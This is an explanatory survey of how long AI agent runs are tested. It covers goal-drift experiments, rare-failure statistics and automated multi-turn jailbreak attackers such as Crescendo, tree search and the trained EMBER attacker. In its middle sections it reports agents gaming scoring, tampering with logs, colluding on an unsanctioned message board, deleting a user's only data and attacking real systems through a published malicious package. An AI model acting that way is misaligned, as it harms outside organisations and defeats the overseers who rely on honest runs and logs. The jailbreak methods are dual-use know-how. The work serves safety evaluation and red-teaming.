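An agent can carry out each action competently and still end up pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave an agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. Over 30 simulated trading quarters, the agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, profit, but contained no instruction to switch.

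The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. Let φ_b be the share of the available money that the agent put into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is φ_b − φ_e, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

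All four models tested drifted in both directions. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt to tell the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal removed most of the drift.

Those sentences were not enough when the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary means, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed more often by not acting than by acting wrongly, since they bought the right stocks with new money but didn't sell the unsuitable ones they already held.

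Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own actions with random text, and drift rose as the number of these random actions grew. They see this as suggestive evidence that agents imitate the pattern of behaviour in their history. The test is loose because an agent that copied the random text would stop using its tools, which the scoring counts as complete drift even though the agent isn't pursuing the other goal.

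Newer models mostly pass the original test of goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. These models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then asked them to continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, when allowed to reason at length first, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. In a harder version where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the assigned goal within ten steps.

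All the models that took over in the pressure test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the result may depend partly on that run. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the system prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including money already invested, GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared. In a second simulation, a hospital emergency room, the effect of an inherited history varied widely with the setting.

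A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned at length first. Most of these models would have passed a 30-step test that started from an empty history.

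### Competent agents that do harm

An agent that abandons its goal or loses track of its plan usually fails its task, and a test that checks the outcome will catch it. Harm done during a successful run is easier to miss. Rahman and colleagues audited their 2,518 runs and found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when space was short.

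Cybersecurity tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

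The agents accumulated shared work over those days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. A test that stopped after four hours would have recorded cheating on a benchmark but missed the days of effort that followed. The coordination couldn't have appeared in a test of a single agent.

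After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

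The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, in a run of 1,881 actions. By about action 70, the model had decided to complete the exercise by publishing a malicious software package to a public repository. At action 82, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that the internet it could see was probably simulated. It published the package around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

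In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test set-up and to the models' mistaken belief that everything was simulated. By September, it had withdrawn part of that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers showed the outputs of Mythos 5's tools, one at a time and without the history, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions.

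The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out. It rose to around 40% after the software replaced older messages with a summary for the second time. The model's stated view therefore changed with what its history contained, not only with the evidence.

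In another experiment, the researchers added a reminder to the recorded run that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one step came between the reminder and the decision, and in 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has already been continuing. The set-up may also contribute, since the recorded steps after the reminder show an agent that has apparently already ignored it. The same pattern appeared in the two other incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

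A short test would have given a misleading picture of Mythos 5 in some ways. The model could usually tell that the system was real when asked about a single tool output, and it usually admitted the risk when asked near the start. But the harmful plan was already in place after about 4% of the run. In replays from action 67, just before the model committed to the plan, it went ahead about 45% of the time. Strong hints that the internet was real increased its stated doubts but did not change that rate. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from uploading the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

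So a test of perhaps a hundred steps could have caught the decision if it had contained the right situation. Before release, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replica, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

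Gradual change played a smaller part in the other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway in all four runs, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, so the original stop was weak evidence of good judgement.

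The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the model probably never reached the internet or never ran out of permitted ways to finish the exercise, so the low overall rate is a poor guide to how it behaves when both happen.

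## How many conversations would a thorough test need?

If a tester sorts user messages into only three kinds (questions, objections and emotional appeals), a one-turn conversation can go three ways, a two-turn conversation nine ways, and a 20-turn conversation 3^20 ways, which is about 3.5 billion. A tester who ran one conversation every second would need about 110 years to try each path once. This count leaves out the model's replies, which can differ between runs even when the user's messages are the same.

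Many of these paths must be equivalent in practice. If only the number of messages of each kind mattered, and not their order, the 3.5 billion paths would reduce to 231 groups. If only the last three messages mattered, they would reduce to 27. The evidence so far supports neither assumption. In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing an early reply changed the final answer about as much as removing a late one. Lu and colleagues did find that the user's latest message accounts for most of the variation in how close a reply stays to the assistant character, which suggests that recent messages matter most.

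Sorting messages into kinds also hides differences in wording that can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 ordinary, non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often small open models would give a harmful answer. Some paraphrases changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. In an extreme case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original request to 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of its 25 paraphrases. Nobody could check the lower figure by direct sampling, but two messages of the same kind can clearly carry very different risks.

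The number of paths that really differ is therefore somewhere between a few dozen and many billions, and nobody knows where. Testers don't try to list them. Huang and colleagues use an automated attacker that learns from the target model's replies. They try several versions of its first message but only one version of each later message, because the number of samples would otherwise grow exponentially. The attacker also picks a strategy before writing each message, which gives it fewer options to explore.

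### Seeing a rare failure once

Instead of listing paths, a tester can draw conversations at random, as users might hold them, and ask how many are enough. Let p be the probability that a conversation drawn this way contains a failure. As with repeated attempts at one goal, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Setting this to 95% and solving for N gives

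N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Testers therefore need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Running 10,000 gives only a 63% chance. A tester who runs 30,000 and sees nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000, but can't rule out a rate of one in 20,000. By the same formula, a million conversations have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for OpenAI's own tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

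Measuring the failure rate takes far more conversations than seeing the failure once. The random error of the estimate, as a share of the true rate, is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. With 30,000 conversations and three expected failures, that is 58%. Reducing it to 10% takes about a hundred failures, which at the same rate means about a million conversations.

Failures this rare still matter because so many people use these systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times a day.

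The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, and simulated users can easily break that assumption. Suppose a failure happens only with one user in a thousand, and in a tenth of that user's conversations. The overall rate is again one in 10,000. If a tester writes 30 simulated users and runs each a thousand times, that makes 30,000 conversations, but the chance that the 30 include a vulnerable user is only about 3%. Running 300 users a hundred times each would take the same number of conversations and raise that chance to about 26%.

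An automated attacker needs fewer conversations to find a failure because it steers towards it, but its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. In Young's *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a multi-turn attack with the same 100 goals took 893 model calls against the weakest of ten models and up to 24,456 against the more robust ones. Success rates measured with different budgets are therefore hard to compare.

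### When the risk rises with depth

Conversation length enters the calculation through p_t, the risk of a failure at turn t if none has occurred earlier. Statisticians who study survival times call this the hazard, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it to describe when models abandon a correct answer in conversations of up to eight turns. A tester can estimate p_t by dividing the number of conversations that fail at turn t by the number still running when that turn begins. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to dialogues of up to ten turns and treats a dialogue that is still safe after the tenth as "right-censored", meaning that whether it would have failed later is unknown.

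A ten-turn test can estimate p_1 to p_10 and nothing beyond. If a failure can't occur before turn 30, a ten-turn test has p = 0, and 1 − (1 − 0)^N is zero for every N, so more conversations can't help. A small early risk leads to almost the same result if it rises steeply later. Consider a failure that occurs in one 100-turn conversation in 10,000. A test with full-length conversations needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of one sighting. The number of ten-turn conversations that would give the same chance depends on how the risk is spread over the turns:

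| Risk at turn t | Chance of a failure within ten turns | Ten-turn conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every turn | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Proportional to t | 1 in 920,000 | 2.75 million |
| Proportional to t³ | 1 in 84 million | 253 million |

In the first row, the short test needs ten times as many conversations, each a tenth as long, so the total number of turns is the same. In the last row, the short test needs more than 800 times as many turns.

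Measured hazards don't follow a single pattern. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a simulated test of patience, in which an agent had to go 20 one-minute steps without eating. GPT-4o mini's risk was low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B tended to fail in the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak in risk and a second rise between minutes 14 and 19, which a ten-step test would have missed. When Tang and colleagues had models argue with a mistaken user, all four models were at lower risk after turn ten than before it, while Wang and colleagues' agents held steady for a while and then collapsed. A tester therefore has to run some long conversations to find out whether the risk rises with depth.

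### What the conversations cost

A model reads the whole history at every turn, so the cost of a conversation grows roughly with the square of its length. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and 500t at turn t, counting its own reply. Over T turns, this adds up to

500 × T(T + 1) / 2

A ten-turn conversation takes 27,500 tokens and a 100-turn conversation about 2.5 million, although the longer transcript contains only 50,000, because the model rereads the history at every turn. The 30,000 long conversations therefore take about 76 billion tokens. The simulated user is usually a model too and rereads the same history, which roughly doubles the total. The judge then reads each transcript at least once.

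Without any savings on repeated text, long conversations take fewer tokens to find a failure only if its risk grows faster than the turn number. If the risk is the same at every turn, 300,000 ten-turn conversations use about 8 billion tokens, roughly a ninth as many as the long test. If the risk is proportional to the turn number, both tests use 76 billion, because the accumulated risk and the token count both grow with T(T + 1)/2. With the cubic risk, the short test needs about 7 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as the long one.

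Caching removes most of the repeated reading. The server keeps the intermediate results from text the model has already processed and reuses them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. The model then processes only the 500 new tokens at each turn, or 50,000 over a 100-turn conversation, which cuts the whole test from 76 billion tokens to 1.5 billion. The bill usually falls by less, because providers tend to charge a reduced price for cached text. If that price were a tenth of the normal one, a 100-turn conversation would cost as much as about 300,000 uncached tokens, roughly an eighth of the full price. Any change early in the history, such as a summary that replaces old messages in an agent run, forces the model to process everything from that point again.

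If cached text were free, a conversation's cost would grow in proportion to its length. Testing with short or long conversations would then cost the same if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a conversation, and any steady rise in risk would make testing with long conversations cheaper.

Branching saves turns as well as tokens. A tester can play the first 80 turns of a conversation once and then continue from that point 100 separate times for 20 turns each. This takes 2,080 turns, compared with 10,000 for 100 separate conversations. However, the continuations share most of their history, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two continuations of the same history, m continuations carry as much information about the overall failure rate as

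m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent conversations. With ρ = 0.01, the 100 continuations are worth about 50 separate conversations, which would have taken 5,000 turns, so branching more than halves the cost. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth only about nine, and nine separate conversations would have taken 900 turns. Laban and colleagues found that small differences in an early reply carry through to the end of a conversation, so ρ may well be large enough to cancel the savings.

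Branching works best when the tester already knows which history is dangerous. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan, the model went ahead with it about 45% of the time, so a handful of replays was enough to see the failure. That rate applies only to runs that reach the same point, so the overall failure rate also depends on how often runs get there.

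### Continuing the most promising conversations

Multilevel splitting estimates both parts in sequence. According to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which uses it on neural networks, the method goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The tester defines intermediate levels L_1, L_2 and so on, each closer to the failure than the last and each reached only through the one before, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

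P(failure) = P(L_1) × P(L_2 | L_1) × … × P(failure | L_K)

For a chatbot that might endorse a delusion, the first level could be a reply that stops questioning the belief, and the second a reply that accepts part of it. Suppose the tester starts 1,000 conversations and 100 reach the first level. The tester copies those 100 histories to make 1,000 again and continues them, and 50 reach the second level. After another round of copying, 20 of the 1,000 end in a full endorsement. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. The tester saw 20 failures in 3,000 pieces of conversation, whereas 3,000 ordinary conversations would probably have contained none.

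The multiplication corrects for the unequal treatment of conversations. If all the pieces were independent, the error in this example would be about 28%, and plain sampling would need about 130,000 conversations to match that. Copied conversations share histories, so the real gain would be smaller.

For single replies, Liu and colleagues use a variant in which every copy carries a weight. Their program writes many replies in parallel, pauses at set points, sorts the unfinished replies into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. If a group holds one unfinished reply with a weight of 1/1,000 and receives four continuations, each gets a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in a failure. It is correct on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

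In their experiments, the method's efficiency depended heavily on how it grouped unfinished stories. For one opening line, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling when it grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score. It was less than half as efficient when it used the toxicity score throughout, probably because the first few words of a story reveal little about how toxic it will become. Conversations seem likely to pose the same difficulty, since many late failures begin with replies that look harmless.

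For some failures, it is easy to measure how close a model has come. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long replies, so a reply of 5,000 tokens is closer to the target than one of 200. Their version of splitting needed only the text of the replies, so they could run it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it took as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts came from an artificial distribution over word fragments, the results can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often real users would get such replies. The prompts were also single messages rather than conversations.

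### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Splitting always runs the target model. Importance sampling runs a different model, one that fails more often, and corrects the count afterwards. If the target model produces a reply x with probability p(x) and the altered model produces it with probability q(x), each failure counts with weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose the target model fails once in 10,000 replies and the altered model once in five, with the same mix of failures. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. A thousand replies from the altered model contain about 200 failures, whose weights add up to 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the 1,000 replies gives the target model's failure rate of one in 10,000.

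Angell and colleagues made the altered models by shifting the activations of small open models in a direction that makes them less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of around one in 10,000 took about 500 samples.

All of these were single replies. For a conversation, Angell and colleagues write out the formula and leave the experiment to future work. A simulated user writes the messages, and the weight of a trajectory becomes a product over the model's replies:

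w(τ) = [p(y_1) / q(y_1)] × [p(y_2) / q(y_2)] × … × [p(y_n) / q(y_n)]

Each probability depends on the history up to that reply. The user's messages cancel out because the same simulated user would have written them with the same probability in either case.

A long product like this can become useless. If the ratio varies by a factor of 1.5 between conversations at each turn, the weights of two conversations can differ by a factor of about 3,300 after 20 turns, and the estimate then depends mainly on the few conversations with the largest weights. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) with the base model it started from. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. Over whole successful runs, however, the logarithm of the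 ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. If these are natural logarithms, the trained agent was about 10^99 times as likely as the base model to produce its own runs.

Better altered models can help. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the target model's weights to make the failure more common, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using events whose true probabilities they could check independently. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training, at estimating how often certain tokens appear in the output when the rate is below one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the estimates were typically within a factor of about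 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is useful when there would otherwise be no estimate, but it's too coarse to show that one model is twice as safe as another.

A more worrying error can go unnoticed. If the altered model learns one way of failing and neglects another, the neglected failures almost never appear in the sample, so the estimate is too low but looks stable. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't guarantee that the sampling method covers paths missing from the sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an extreme case in very small models, where importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as exactly zero. A badly designed scheme can even do much worse than plain sampling, as *Splitting for Rare Event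 Simulation* (2007) explains for random processes in general.

Changing the definition of a failure after sampling can also make estimates inaccurate. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold once sampling had finished, so that more stories counted as failures. Two methods that sample from a separately learned distribution then gave estimates about 60% away from the reference value, because that distribution targeted the old definition. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%. This matters for safety testers, who often revise what their judges count as harmful.

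### Has anyone done this for whole trajectories?

Testers of other systems already estimate failure rates over sequences of events. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) combines splitting with importance sampling to estimate these rates for simulated self-driving cars. Testers can also measure danger throughout a simulated drive, for example by tracking the distance to the nearest vehicle.

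Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures. It trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for causing a failure and for taking steps that are probable in ordinary operation. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models of up to 8 billion parameters that continue a conversation from Reddit. On Llama 3.1 8B, its attacker succeeded about five times as often as existing methods, using text that was about twice as likely to occur. The conversations had only three rounds. Training builds a tree of exchanges that doubles at every turn, so at 20 turns it would have about a million branches. The method also has no correction step, so it produces examples of plausible failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

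*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) comes closest to applying splitting to agent runs. It runs a language-model agent many times in parallel, updates each run's importance weight after every step, and uses the weights to decide which runs to copy. It does this to imitate a better-performing agent and doesn't estimate failure rates. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for long conversations or agent runs calculated by splitting or importance sampling.

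Splitting looks like the easier method for outside testers to try first. Importance sampling needs the exact probability that the target model gives to each reply, which companies rarely reveal in full for closed models. For a conversation, splitting only requires the tester to copy the history and continue it, which a programmer can already do through an ordinary interface. For an agent, the tester would also have to copy its files and the outside systems it uses. It is harder to design a score that detects a conversation moving towards failure while its replies still look normal.

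## How do automated attackers search several turns ahead?

Like splitting, automated attackers depend on a score that shows when a conversation is moving towards failure. They don't have to estimate how common the failure is, so they can use all their samples on the conversations that look most likely to reach it.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, set out a loop that fits most published attackers. Their subject is jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content that it normally refuses. Besides the attacker A and the target model M, the loop has a judge S, which scores each reply against the goal g, and a control rule C, which decides what happens next:

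x_t ~ A(g, H_t)

y_t ~ M(H_t, x_t)

s_t = S(g, y_t)

d_t = C(H_t, x_t, y_t, s_t)

The sign ~ means the message or reply is a random sample. In search terms, the history is the state and the next message is the move. The decision d_t can be to continue to the next turn, retry the current one with a reworded message, go back to an earlier point, or stop.

Suppose the goal is to make the tutoring bot agree that 91 is prime, and the judge scores replies from 1 (a firm correct answer) to 5 (agreement). If the bot's reply to the first objection scores 1, the control rule may have the attacker reword the objection. If the bot hedges on the new version and scores 3, the attacker continues to the next turn. After several 1s in a row, the attacker may return to the start and try another approach.

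### Scripts, plans and adaptive messages

The simplest attacker is a script of user messages that the tester writes in advance, using only what they already know about models in general. Every model gets the same messages, so the results are easy to compare, but a script can't follow up when a model wavers.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues compare five jailbreak methods. Three write the whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts, then reword a message if the model resists. The other two, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the latest reply. Crescendo starts with a harmless topic and moves gradually towards the goal, while X-Teaming divides the planning and writing among several models. When the researchers gave Crescendo the message writers from the other methods, its success rate fell substantially. Changing its retry and control rules had less effect. This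 is consistent with the idea that reading the replies helps, although the message writers also differ in other ways.

An adaptive attacker of this kind still chooses each message mostly based on the model's replies so far. Nothing in the loop predicts which of two possible messages would lead to a failure five turns later.

### Searching a tree of conversations

An automated attacker can try several options and keep those that score highest. TAP, short for "tree of attacks with pruning", does this with single prompts. As *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it, the attacker writes several variations of each prompt it has kept, a filter removes those that no longer pursue the goal, and a judge scores the target model's replies from 0 to 10. The attacker keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The multi-turn attack that Young replicated builds a similar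 tree out of conversations, extending several in parallel and dropping those with low scores.

Pruning by the latest score can discard the conversations that matter most for finding late failures. For example, one opening might lead the tutoring bot to hedge at turn 2 (a score of 3) but hold firm from then on. Another might get a firm correct answer at turn 2 (a score of 1), but the bot gives way at turn 4. An attacker that keeps only the higher-scoring opening at turn 2 loses the one that would have worked.

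Monte Carlo tree search avoids this by playing each candidate move forward before judging it. In *LLaVAShield* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, the attacker adds a new message to the tree and then continues the conversation for up to k further turns. The value of the message comes from the last of those replies:

z = (s_(t+k) − 1) / 4

This turns a score from 1 to 5 into a number from 0 to 1. The procedure then passes z back up the tree to every earlier message on that path, so the attacker returns more often to openings that led to high scores. If the attacker looks far enough ahead, the second opening in the example gets a value of 1, even though its early score was the lowest possible. *RedTWIZ* (2025) uses a related design that passes success rates up the tree and prunes the branches where they are low. Looking ahead takes a lot of compute, since each candidate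 message can require up to k more exchanges with the target model.

### Rewinding a conversation

These trees all depend on the tester being able to return to an earlier point in the history and continue differently. Auditing agents also use this ability. An auditing agent is a model that receives a general instruction, such as to check whether the target model supports a user's destructive plans, and then runs the investigation itself. In the standard version of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, the auditor can roll a conversation back or restart it with a new system prompt.

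Rewinding saves turns and makes messages easier to compare, because when two messages are sent from the same history, the replies differ only because of the messages and chance. It also removes refusals from the history, where they could make the model more likely to refuse again.

These advantages make the final transcript hard to interpret. Suppose a failure requires the model to go along with five messages in a row, and it goes along with each one half the time. An ordinary conversation gets through all five with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. If the auditor can try each message up to four times, the probability is

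(1 − 0.5^4)^5 ≈ 72%

The surviving transcript looks like a single conversation in which the model gave in five times, and it doesn't show how many attempts the auditor discarded. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers removed the rollback and restart tools from Petri's auditor, mainly to avoid having to choose which branch to score. They also had to rewrite test instructions that told the auditor to retry freely whenever the model declined.

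In *ANCHOR* (2026), an auditor uses the same method to test whether coding agents will help build harmful software. If the agent refuses partway through, the auditor goes back to the last saved version of the agent's completed code and tries a different approach.

### Training an attacker with EMBER

Tree search starts over for each new goal, whereas a trained attacker keeps what it has learned in its weights, so it can write a good early message without trying out alternatives. EMBER, a Google DeepMind method from Huang and colleagues, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this.

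Huang and colleagues sort ways of writing tests into three families by how they use the target model. Methods based on prior knowledge, such as fixed benchmark tests or an untrained model simply given the goal, don't use the target at all. Methods based on offline interaction learn from exchanges they did not choose. As an example, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 140,000 real conversations to infer from a reply the user message that might have caused it. Methods based on online interaction send their own messages to the target and learn from its replies. By this definition, an adaptive attacker that only reads the conversation so far belongs to the offline family, because it never learns how the target responds to the message it is currently writing.

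EMBER is an online method trained by reinforcement learning. For each test case, the attacker writes 32 versions of its first message, and each version starts a separate conversation. Conversation k earns a reward r_k. In the formula the researchers give, the training signal is

A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward of the 32 conversations and σ is their standard deviation. If 8 conversations succeed with a reward of 1 and 24 fail with a reward of 0, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the attacker more likely to send the messages it used in successful conversations and less likely to send those it used in failed ones. The target model does not change.

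The reward depends on the task. In one task, the attacker tries to make the target model retract a correct answer to a factual question. The reward comes from the probability that the target model assigns to phrases such as "I made a mistake", so the attacker can learn from attempts that almost succeed. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which is easiest with open models. In a second task, the user has stated a preference, such as a dislike of brown furniture, and another model checks whether a later reply goes against it. The third task is jailbreaking, where the reward is based on matching a harmful text, a model's rating of how harmful the reply is, or both.

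Only the first message gets 32 versions, because doing the same at every turn would take 1,024 conversations for two turns and 32,768 for three. Each second message therefore follows a different first message, so the second messages can't be compared as fairly as the first ones, which all start from the same history. If a conversation succeeds, both messages get the same reward, even if one of them didn't contribute.

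The attacker succeeded much more often when it chose a strategy, such as asking for clarification, before each message. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, telling the attacker its goal raised success from below 10% to about 40%, and adding the strategy step raised it to almost 80%. Giving the attacker example strategies didn't help further. The researchers also had to penalise repetition, because the attacker otherwise sent the same message at every turn.

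The headline success rates are 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks, after a few thousand queries to the target model. They are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the headline takes the better of two attackers, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. Averaging the published results for each method separately gives a less uniform picture:

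| Task | Fixed tests | Untrained attacker | EMBER, one message | EMBER, two messages | Better of the two per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracting a correct answer | 4% | 2% | 42% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignoring a stated preference | 25% | 8% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Jailbreaking | not tested | 4% | 77% | 35% | 77% |

The claim that fixed tests find few failures holds for the first task, where the old benchmark found none in three of the five models and only one in a fourth. On the second task, the fixed tests beat EMBER on average, with failure rates of 35% to 40% on three models. That benchmark has only 20 cases, so 40% means eight failures.

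The results are weaker evidence for searching several turns ahead. The one-message attacker did far better at jailbreaking, and success fell in a further test on Mistral as the number of generated messages rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suspect that more messages make it harder to tell which one earned the reward. They also suspect that an untrained attacker prefers direct messages that try to cause the failure at once, so it rarely samples indirect ones that would lead to it later. They still favour writing two messages because this can uncover failures that occur only in the later turn.

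Each trained attacker also tended to settle on a single attack pattern, so its success rate measures how often that one pattern works. Other effective patterns could go unnoticed.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker on a tree of conversations, so that it tries several versions of later messages as well as the first. At each turn, for up to five turns, the attacker writes four possible next messages for every active conversation. The method removes malformed and off-topic branches, then keeps a random selection of the rest up to a limit. It ignores harmfulness scores when choosing branches, so an opening that looks harmless is as likely to survive as one that looks harmful. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply in it crosses the harm threshold and 0 otherwise.

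Guo and colleagues trained the attacker against a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on twelve others. It had one conversation of up to five turns per goal and used no tree search. It succeeded on 81.5% of goals on average, versus about 37% for X-Teaming, the best earlier method in their comparison. Against Claude 4 Sonnet it succeeded on 71%. Because it transfers this well from such a weak model, the attacker has probably learned general persuasion tactics, and may not have learned much about planning against a particular model.

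### Which early message deserves the credit?

When a conversation fails at turn 5, the cause may be turn 1, turn 4 or both together. Deciding how to divide the reward among the turns is called credit assignment. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, a reward given only at the end can credit the last step too much or the important earlier steps too little.

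He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, measure credit by deletion. They take a successful jailbreak, remove one earlier turn, keep the final message as it was, and have the target model answer again. The credit for turn t is the fall in the harmfulness of the final reply:

c_t = r(original final reply) − r(final reply without turn t)

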